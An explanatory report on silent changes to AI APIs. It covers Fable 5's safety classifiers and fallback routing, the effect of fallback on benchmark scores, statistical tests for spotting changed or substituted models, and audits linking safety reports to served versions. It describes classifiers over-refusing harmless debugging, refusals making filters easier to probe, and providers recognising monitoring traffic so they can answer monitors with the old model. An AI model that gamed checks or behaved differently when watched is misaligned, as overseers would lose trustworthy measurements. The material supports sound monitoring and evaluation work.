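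Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its announcement doesn't mention retraining Fable 5, which suggests that the weights stayed the same, but it doesn't say so and outsiders can't check.

A few days later, users complained that Fable 5 had got worse. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic replied on X that some routine coding tasks would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

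The safeguards changed again on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, the fallback model for biology was Claude Opus 5.

| From (2026) | What changed under the name Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with visible filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and a hidden one for frontier AI development |
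| Week of 11 June | A visible fallback to Opus 4.8 replaces the hidden safeguard |
| 12 June | No access |
| 1 July | Broader cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier |

The launch version was available for only about three days. Anthropic's reference page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists the model as legacy, with retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027. Researchers can still send requests to claude-fable-5, but they cannot repeat a test on the system that was running on 10 June.

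### How fallback changes a score

When one model answers some of a test's questions and a second model answers the rest, the result is a mixture of the two:

$$\text{score} = (1-f)\times\text{requested model} + f\times\text{fallback model}$$

$f$ is the share of questions that fall back to Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 alone would score 90% and Opus 4.8 would score 70%. If a quarter of the questions fall back, the expected score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70, or 85%. The formula is exact if each model's score covers only the questions it answered. If the scores cover the whole test, the formula is an approximation that assumes the flagged questions are typical.

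Anthropic's system card has figures for checking this approximation. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts, so the formula predicts a score of 86.9%. Its actual score was 84.3%. Opus 4.8 took over partway through a task and may have had trouble continuing another model's work. The flagged tasks may also have been harder than average. But if Anthropic ran 445 attempts with Fable 5, as it did with each of the other two models, chance alone could move the score by about three points.

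If Fable 5 does at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the questions it answers itself, the combined score should not fall below Opus 4.8's own score, however hard the flagged questions are. If the combined score is lower by more than chance allows, the fallback model didn't simply answer the flagged questions as it normally would. The tester may have counted blocked requests as failures, switching models may have disrupted the work, or something else may have changed in the model or the test.

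Counting refusals as failures can greatly lower a model's score. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second with fallback to Opus 4.8, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the same test in Anthropic's evaluation. If Fable 5 was as accurate on the questions it answered, it must have refused about 41% of the test questions.

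Both scores are correct. The higher one measures what users get with fallback on, and the lower one measures what they get with the API's default settings. The difference is small on a test that rarely triggers the classifiers. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable 5's results before and after the suspension on two parts of APEX-SWE, the company's software-engineering test, and on APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks.

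| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, connecting software systems | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| APEX-SWE, debugging from system records | 69.7 | 50.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6 | 43.3 |

Mercor's results are what one would expect from a classifier that flags harmless debugging. Scores on professional tasks hardly changed, and nearly all the loss on APEX-SWE came from debugging. Fable 5's overall APEX-SWE score dropped about ten points to 54.8. Fallback alone could explain the drop, since the score was still well above Opus 4.8's 45.3. About half the tasks would have had to fall back, assuming those tasks were typical and none had fallen back in June.

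A much larger fall would need another explanation. Suppose Fable 5's score on a debugging test dropped from 80 to 24, while Opus 4.8 scored 45 on the same tasks. Even if every task fell back to Opus 4.8, the score should be about 45. But if the tester counted blocked requests as failures, a refusal rate of 70% would lower the score from 80 to 24 with no change in the model's ability. A different set of tasks or a fault in the test software could also lower the score. A record of which requests the API refused, and which model answered each of the others, would help the tester tell these explanations apart.

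### What a refusal reason lets an evaluator do

Test software can easily mistake a refusal for a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error. If the classifier acts before the model writes anything, the answer is empty. *Fallbacks*, a UK AI Security Institute guide to the evaluation software Inspect, warns that a task refused this way typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect can be set to report an error instead.

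The API now labels refusals and usually names a category, such as cybersecurity, biology, frontier language models or attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Evaluators can therefore measure $f$ directly and publish separate scores for the questions Fable 5 answered, for Fable 5 with fallback, and for Fable 5 with refusals counted as failures.

Refusal reasons also help evaluators tell a changed filter from a changed model. Suppose Fable 5 refuses 5% of a test's questions in June and 40% in July. If its accuracy is steady on the questions it accepted both times, the broader filter probably caused the fall in the total score. Comparing its accuracy on all the questions it accepted in June with its accuracy on all those it accepted in July could mislead, because the broader filter may have removed mostly easy or mostly hard ones.

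Evaluators who turn fallback on have to check the served-model string or the usage record, as well as the refusal notice, to see which model answered. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic's servers usually send its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses contain no marker of a switch, because no model refused.

Two testers using the same pair of models could also get different output depending on whether they stream the answer. If a classifier interrupts an answer being streamed piece by piece, the fallback model continues from the text already written. If the tester asked for the whole answer at once, the fallback model starts again from the beginning.

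Visible refusals make filters easier to probe, as Anthropic had feared. The company now charges for some refusals, including those in the biology and frontier-model categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose categories in which it had measured few false positives. Evaluators who test the limits of those filters in good faith also have to pay.

A refusal reason covers only the safeguards a provider chooses to report. The original hidden safeguard produced no refusal, so even an evaluator who recorded every field would have found nothing unusual. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic described it in the system card.

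### Rerouted requests at OpenAI

OpenAI has also answered flagged requests with a less capable model. It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with additional cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described it as the company's most capable model in that field so far. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user reported noticing on 12 February that Codex had become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the model field, although they had selected GPT-5.3-Codex.

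The substitution left evidence that Anthropic's hidden safeguard would not have left, but the user had to look for it. The substitution was also deliberate, unlike the routing fault that sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers in 2025.

OpenAI's classifiers also made mistakes. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* describes an April 2026 report that Codex had flagged someone who was reorganising their own program's user interface code and had written no security-related prompts. OpenAI staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. By then, a flagged request could move a user from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.2. A coding benchmark run through Codex could therefore have mixed results from two models even if none of its tasks involved hacking.

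The same test might go differently through OpenAI's API, which has different safeguards from Codex. OpenAI warns that it may temporarily limit an API customer's access to the model while it reviews suspicious activity. The evaluator would then have missing results to explain, whereas a Codex user might have answers from GPT-5.2.

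## Statistical tests for a changed or substituted model

When OpenAI sent Codex requests to GPT-5.2, the response named the substitute model. If the served-model string stays the same, outsiders can look for a change only in the answers, and they have to distinguish it from ordinary variation. Statistical tests can help determine whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date and whether it runs the model its provider advertises.

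A tester can detect a change over time using only earlier answers from the same endpoint, but checking a model's identity requires a trusted reference copy. For an open-weight model, the published weights can serve as that copy, but outsiders have none for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Some researchers use another endpoint as the reference instead. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) assumes that the tester can reach an endpoint that serves the model faithfully, and *KBF* (2026) takes its references from one fixed provider for each model on OpenRouter. This approach can expose a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, but not a developer that has changed the model behind its own API, because that API is the reference.

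### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

A test for changes has to be cheap enough to run every hour or every day. One earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a much smaller test. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with its log probabilities. Fine-tuning or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to shift the probabilities that follow any prompt, even one unrelated to the purpose of the change.

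The test has five steps:

1. Send "x" several times on each of two dates, for example ten times. Each response lists the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely first tokens, depending on the provider.
2. Fill the gaps. If a token appears in some lists but not in others, give it the lowest logprob in each list that lacks it, since its true value can't be higher than that.
3. Average each token's logprob on each date, which evens out the noise that server load causes.
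4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average the differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Put all 20 responses together, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compute $S$ again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

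Suppose only three tokens appear. Their average logprobs are −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in May and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.0 in June. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so $S$ is 0.1. If only 1% of the random splits produce a value that large, noise is an unlikely explanation.

To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 conversations, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They used it to compare three tests on five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. The table reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that an altered model produces a larger test result than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

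| Test | Accuracy (AUC) | Smallest deletion reliably detected | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 of the weights or less | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing (explained below) | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The error bars for the first two accuracy figures overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is that it costs less than a thousandth as much. Log-probability tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

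All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights. One step of LoRA changed the smallest model about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Anthropic listed parameter-efficient methods, which include LoRA, among the possible mechanisms of Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

### Changes on live endpoints

In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers and collected more than 1.7 million responses. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, run every hour on that many endpoints, would produce about 230 false alarms a day even if no provider changed anything. They compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it and, to limit false alarms, reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An $S$ of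 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this threshold excludes the small changes the method can detect in the laboratory.

They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the published weights don't change. The other three included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

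The 19 endpoints that OpenAI itself runs showed no changes. That is compatible with Facchini's finding that GPT-4.1 answered differently in September 2026 than a year earlier, because the monitoring covered only the first few months of that year and a modest shift would not have met the strict rule.

Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about the early cases. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' help, the researchers couldn't tell a new model from new hardware. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by the host Chutes, the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which points to a change in how the software turns tokens into text.

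### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered a test request, only 164 (23%) returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the first one's score (its logit) is higher by a gap $g$. At temperature $T$, the model picks the first token with probability

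$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and the provider makes a tiny change that raises the first token's logit 0.05 above the second's. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a tester would need about 25,000 samples on each of the two dates compared for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a temperature of 0.05, dividing by the temperature widens the logit gap to 1, so the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and about 66 samples per date are enough.

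A low temperature makes a change easier to detect only if the top tokens are nearly tied. For two tokens, each sample gives $p(1-p)/T^2$ of information about the gap between their scores, where $p$ is the probability of the first token and $T$ is the temperature. With an exact tie, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.05 raises this from 0.25 to 100. If the first token leads by 1, the same change lowers it from about 0.2 to less than a millionth, because the model picks the first token almost every time and a small shift in the scores rarely changes the output. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as a language model's temperature approaches zero, its sensitivity to almost any small change in the weights grows without limit if the top tokens tie, and falls to zero if one token leads.

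Exact ties should be extremely rare, but hardware rounding and run-to-run noise make them fairly common in practice. To find them, a tester sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints and found at least one such prompt on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. A prompt that produces a tie on one host often produces one on another host of the same model, but on a different model it is hardly more likely to do so than any other prompt.

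The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. If the model used to answer a prompt with either of two tokens about equally often and now always gives the same one, something has changed. On TinyChange, this test reached an accuracy of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best other text-only test reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67.

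Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change, which they defined as at least four days of one pattern followed by at least four days of another. They could confirm the cause of only one of these changes. On 29 January, the host Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with about twice as many weights.

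Together AI had announced the redirect, so it doesn't meet Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* nevertheless describes the redirect as made "silently (though with a public announcement)" and calls the new model entirely different.

Together AI's *Deprecations* describes the replacement as an upgraded version of the same lineage. The company's policy allows automatic redirects only to models with similar behaviour and pricing, and the company says a silent redirect to a materially different model "would be misleading". The policy's list of disqualifying differences includes a large shift in behaviour but not a doubling of the number of weights.

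Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suspect that the other two hosts made a similar swap.

These results come mostly from small or cheap models, since the researchers excluded any endpoint with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. Many frontier models would be harder to monitor this way. With some, such as Claude Opus 5, a tester can't lower the temperature to magnify small differences between nearly tied tokens. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle because the first visible token comes after hundreds of hidden ones. Chauvin and colleagues had to drop two Amazon Bedrock endpoints for this reason.

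### Comparing an endpoint with published weights

Researchers can't verify a model's identity just by asking it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models name their family and developer but can't reliably report their size or precision. A hidden system prompt telling a Gemma, Mistral or Qwen model that it was Llama usually made it give the wrong name. Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero also fails. Across 100 prompts, the output of various hosts never exactly matched what the researchers got by running the same weights themselves.

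A better approach compares many answers from the endpoint with many from the reference and tests whether both sets could come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference between the two sets by lining up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counting the positions at which they match. They then compute

$$D = (\text{match within reference}) + (\text{match within endpoint}) - 2\times(\text{match between them})$$

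Suppose two reference answers match at 20% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If a reference answer and an endpoint answer also match at 20%, then $D$ is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40, or zero. If they match at only 16%, $D$ is 0.08. Statisticians call this kind of measure a maximum mean discrepancy. To see how large $D$ can get by chance, the tester computes it for many pairs of samples that both come from the reference.

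Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked themselves, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. The median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only difference was 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles.

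"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to the hosts, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published weights. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Each test cost less than a dollar, so anyone could have repeated it at the time.

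A host can fail a test without having cheated. Cai and colleagues warn that differences in serving software can lead to false results even for a reputable host. A tester can avoid some of these errors by running the reference model at the host's precision, if the host publishes it, as Together AI does for Kimi K3.1 Pro in its *Changelog* (2026).

### When a provider replaces only some of the answers

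A host that wants to save money without being detected could send a small share of requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from the original. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, model equality testing flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest host.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for partial substitution. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, but these choices tend to affect all of a host's answers, while a substitute model affects only the answers it writes. The test therefore adjusts for whatever the answers have in common and then counts the ones that still look odd.

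The tester collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and runs the advertised model's published weights over each answer to see how likely the model was to write it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.7 for a token with a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. At every position the tester can also compute how much surprisal to expect, because a model is less predictable in some places than in others. Excess surprisal is the total for the answer minus the expected total. Dividing it by its standard deviation gives a score:

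$$z=\frac{\text{actual surprisal}-\text{expected surprisal}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the expected total under the model is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a total of 58 has a $z$ of 3.6. The test recalculates all the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. The test then counts the answers with a $z$ above 3.

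If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest host would have about 0.3 odd answers in 200, but real settings produce more. Mei and colleagues simulated 16 to 19 honest configurations for each kind of test and set the limit high enough for all of them to pass, which allowed five to eight odd answers. If a host replaces 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute, and a substantial share of those must look odd before the test flags the host.

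They evaluated the test on 143,955 responses from live APIs. They measured false alarms at 26 endpoints that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and that they classed as honest. The highest rate at any of these endpoints was 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they generated from the advertised model. The table shows how often the test detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were sampled at a fixed temperature, while long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings.

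| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The test is good at detecting substitutes from other model families but bad at detecting the previous release of the same model, a natural choice for a host that wants to hide the swap. When the older Qwen's answers came from its developer's platform, the test detected no more than 7% of the mixtures of long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

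Harmless settings can also cause false alarms if the tester hasn't allowed for them. The Qwen developer's own endpoint penalises repeated words. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the configurations they counted as honest, the test wrongly flagged that endpoint 26.9% of the time. Another host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones.

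Mei and colleagues also could not be sure that the hosts of all 26 endpoints were honest. They relied on the hosts' documentation and a short check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so they could have included a host that secretly replaced a few answers.

### The developer's own API as the reference

For closed models, the best available reference is the developer's API, and comparing resellers with it has revealed serious problems. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These unofficial services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. The researchers identified 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three in depth.

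Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower through the resellers than through the official API and sometimes nearly twice as high. A safety researcher using a reseller could therefore have published a false alarm about the named model or missed a real danger. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model answered but can't prove it.

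Developers of open-weight models have reason to test hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes checks of the companies that serve them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, such as a search function, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. An F1 score combines the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The verifier also measures the share of calls in a valid format.

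Because Kimi's answers vary from run to run, Moonshot first compared its official API with itself. The model K2-0905 averaged 84%, so Moonshot set the pass mark for hosts at 80%. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025.

| Host | Tool calls | Agreement with official API (F1) | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
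| Together AI | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Agents built on Nebius's version would have used tools about half as often as the same agents on Moonshot's API, and this could have appeared as a weakness of Kimi in an agent benchmark. The gap could have arisen even if both companies ran the same model. Moonshot advises hosts to update their software, force tool calls into a valid format, and rename the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them. Its own API did this renaming automatically, so a host could run exactly the same weights and still get worse results. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer trying to match Moonshot's results recommends versions of the model with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation into the text the model reads.

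Moonshot later extended the checks. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported, but wide differences between hosts remained. The newer version first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests mathematics, coding, tool use and reading text in images. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. These tests reveal faulty deployments, including some caused by quantization, but don't establish which weights a host is running.

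Moonshot also competes with the companies it grades, since it sells access to the same models. Hosts and customers can partly check its results because it publishes the test software and half of the test requests. The unpublished half makes it harder for a host to prepare only for the test.

### Why providers withhold log probabilities

Logprobs would make outside monitoring much easier, but they can also help people copy a model. Chauvin and colleagues cite work that used logprobs to work out the internal dimensions of commercial models and to recover the layer of weights that turns internal calculations into token scores. Other researchers used logprobs to reconstruct the prompt a model had received, which could expose a provider's hidden instructions. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers restricted a related API feature after researchers showed it could reveal a model's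 full set of scores.

This is a sound reason for caution with a frontier model whose weights are secret, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models. Chauvin therefore asks providers to return logprobs for open-weight models and for others that nobody has much reason to steal. Among the hosts that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned no logprobs, even for open-weight models.

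A provider of a closed model could compromise by returning logprobs for only one token, and only on a few fixed prompts, which would reveal little to anyone trying to copy the model. But the provider would then know which requests came from monitors.

### Test traffic that a provider can recognise

A provider could easily recognise an hourly request consisting of the letter "x". A dishonest one could answer that request with the old model, or with its stored logprobs, and use a cheaper model for everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe the same trick for public benchmarks, whose questions a provider can match against a list. A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model could send fewer there whenever somebody repeats a prompt many times.

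Testers can make this harder by varying their prompts and sending them from ordinary accounts. API-TAIL has an advantage because it needs only one answer to each prompt and can use realistic conversations. Chauvin and colleagues argue that cheating would be risky for the provider, since inconsistencies might appear elsewhere and being caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update. That risk may deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but it is less likely to deter the resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, because individuals with no public identity run 15 of the 17 services.

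Providers can also obstruct monitoring without intending to. On 24 September 2025, requests to the GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted one. Anyone monitoring these models through OpenRouter now has to pay for 15 unneeded tokens per request.

### Whether a detected change matters for safety

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that make no practical difference. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with scores on a set of programming problems and found that distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences ($R^2 = 0.392$). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but had similar accuracy, often because both got nearly every problem wrong in different ways. None of the tests measures whether a model has become easier to jailbreak.

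Missing a real change is more dangerous than reporting a false one. Changes to the weights tend to show up on almost any prompt, but changes to filters and routing show up only on prompts that trigger them. A monitor that sent only the prompt "x" before and after Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier would probably have detected no change.

Chauvin and colleagues propose using cheap monitoring to decide when to run more expensive tests. For safety, researchers would keep dated results from refusal and jailbreak tests and repeat those tests after every alarm, with enough trials to distinguish a real shift from noise. To catch changes in filters, the regular monitoring would also have to include prompts close to the boundary between what a filter allows and blocks. These cost more than single-letter prompts, and sending them regularly could get the account closed.

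## Linking published safety reports to the served model

Outsiders who don't have a trusted copy of a closed model have to rely on what its developer publishes to link the model to its safety tests. A complete chain of custody would let them trace an answer they received to the model version that produced it, and then to that version's safety results. Abraham and Bucknall looked for such a chain at nine developers in 2026 and found none that was complete.

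### How the scorecard works

The Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven inference hosts, including Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Together AI. All nine developers had a public API and at least one published safety document, and their models were large enough that the EU's rules for general-purpose AI plausibly applied.

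The scorecard has 29 questions for developers, such as whether a safety report specifies the exact version tested and whether the change log covers changes in refusals. Most are yes-or-no questions worth one point. Questions with a numerical answer, such as how many days' notice a company gives before it retires a model, are worth up to three. The maximum is 37 points. There are four separate questions for hosts.

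One author did all the scoring, using only public documents and ordinary API access. Each score has a recorded source, an access date and a quoted passage, and the evidence has more than 270 entries. The other author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but didn't score the companies independently. If every company scored zero on a question, both authors searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

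### Many safety results, no traceable version

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documents names that stay fixed to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Names the tested version by a fixed name that customers can request | 1 of 9 |
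| Lets an outsider trace an API response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which dated version runs in its chat product | 0 of 7 |

The last row leaves out Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chat product.

Developers may test safety carefully despite the zeros. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, shows how refusal rates changed from Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI's report on Grok 4.1 corrects an error in earlier results. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the companies publish substantial evaluations but don't tie them to the systems that customers use.

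Eight of the nine developers keep a change log, but mostly to record new models and prices. Four developers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions according to the paper's text, but three according to the score printed beside it. Only two mark changes that affect safety, so customers of the other seven might not learn from a change log that a filter had become stricter.

A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviewed the documents of seven developers and six hosts and found no complete chain either. To count as complete, a chain also had to include a clear account of which changes lead the company to repeat its safety tests. In small experiments, behaviour varied between endpoints for DeepSeek V3 and between languages within a single deployment. Without a public link to a tested version, the researchers couldn't tell whether the published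 evaluations covered the behaviour they saw.

### GPT-5 and the missing version name

GPT-5 was one of the best-documented models in the sample. Abraham and Bucknall tried to follow the link from the API to OpenAI's safety results:

1. An auditor requests the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 and gets an answer with that name in the model field.
2. The auditor opens OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a forty-page report with safety scores for several variants, broken down by type of harmful content.
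3. The scores belong to systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. OpenAI doesn't state in the card which dated snapshot either name refers to, so the auditor can't tell which scores apply to the answer.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the snapshot with that date is probably the launch version, and the system card probably describes something very close to it. But a reader of the card can't rule out that OpenAI tested a slightly earlier version. OpenAI could resolve this by adding the snapshot's name to the card. The auditor would still have to trust that the servers run the version named in the API response.

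Usage policies at all nine developers apply to the whole service rather than to particular versions, and Abraham and Bucknall also count this against OpenAI. This seems a smaller problem. Usage policies mainly set out what customers may do, and an auditor who knows when a test took place can look up the archived policy from that date. The filters that enforce a policy affect test results much more, and archived policies don't show how those filters were set.

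### Claude Opus 4.7 and its exceptions

Anthropic is the only developer that got a point for naming the tested version. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation of Anthropic's April report, states that all results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, unless otherwise specified. Anthropic's documentation describes names like claude-opus-4-7 as fixed, and Google Cloud lists the model under the same name. Anthropic's launch announcement directs readers to the system card for the full safety evaluations. A customer who sees claude-opus-4-7 in a response can therefore find the right report in a few minutes.

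Anthropic scored zero on tracing a response to its evaluation because Abraham and Bucknall apply a stricter standard than their own definition suggests. The definition requires only that an outsider can use public information to match a response to the report on the served version, and Anthropic comes close to meeting it. But they explain the zero by the lack of a way to verify that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones the company tested, which no developer in the sample offers. The finding that none of the nine developers passed therefore covers two very different gaps. OpenAI could close most of the gap in public information with a sentence in its system card. Closing the verification gap requires technical proof, part of which the host Replicate offers by labelling each deployment with a code computed from its contents.

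The words "unless it specifies otherwise" matter most for the gravest risks. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic ran the automated tests on several snapshots, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score any version got on each test. Expert testing takes longer, so the experts worked with a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot.

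One of the automated tests covers the steps of designing and obtaining a dangerous virus. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and it reported 0.82 for Opus 4.7. That score may come from a version that no customer can use. An outsider checking the score through the API would encounter the refusals that Anthropic had removed for the test.

Taking the highest score also tends to overstate ability, because it favours whichever version had a lucky run. Suppose five versions all have a true score of 0.78, and random error moves each result by about 0.03 (one standard deviation). A single result will average 0.78, but the highest of the five will average about 0.81, which is above the threshold. Overestimating is sensible for a safety decision, because Anthropic wants to know the most that the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. But the highest score is an estimate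 of that upper limit, not a measurement of the released model.

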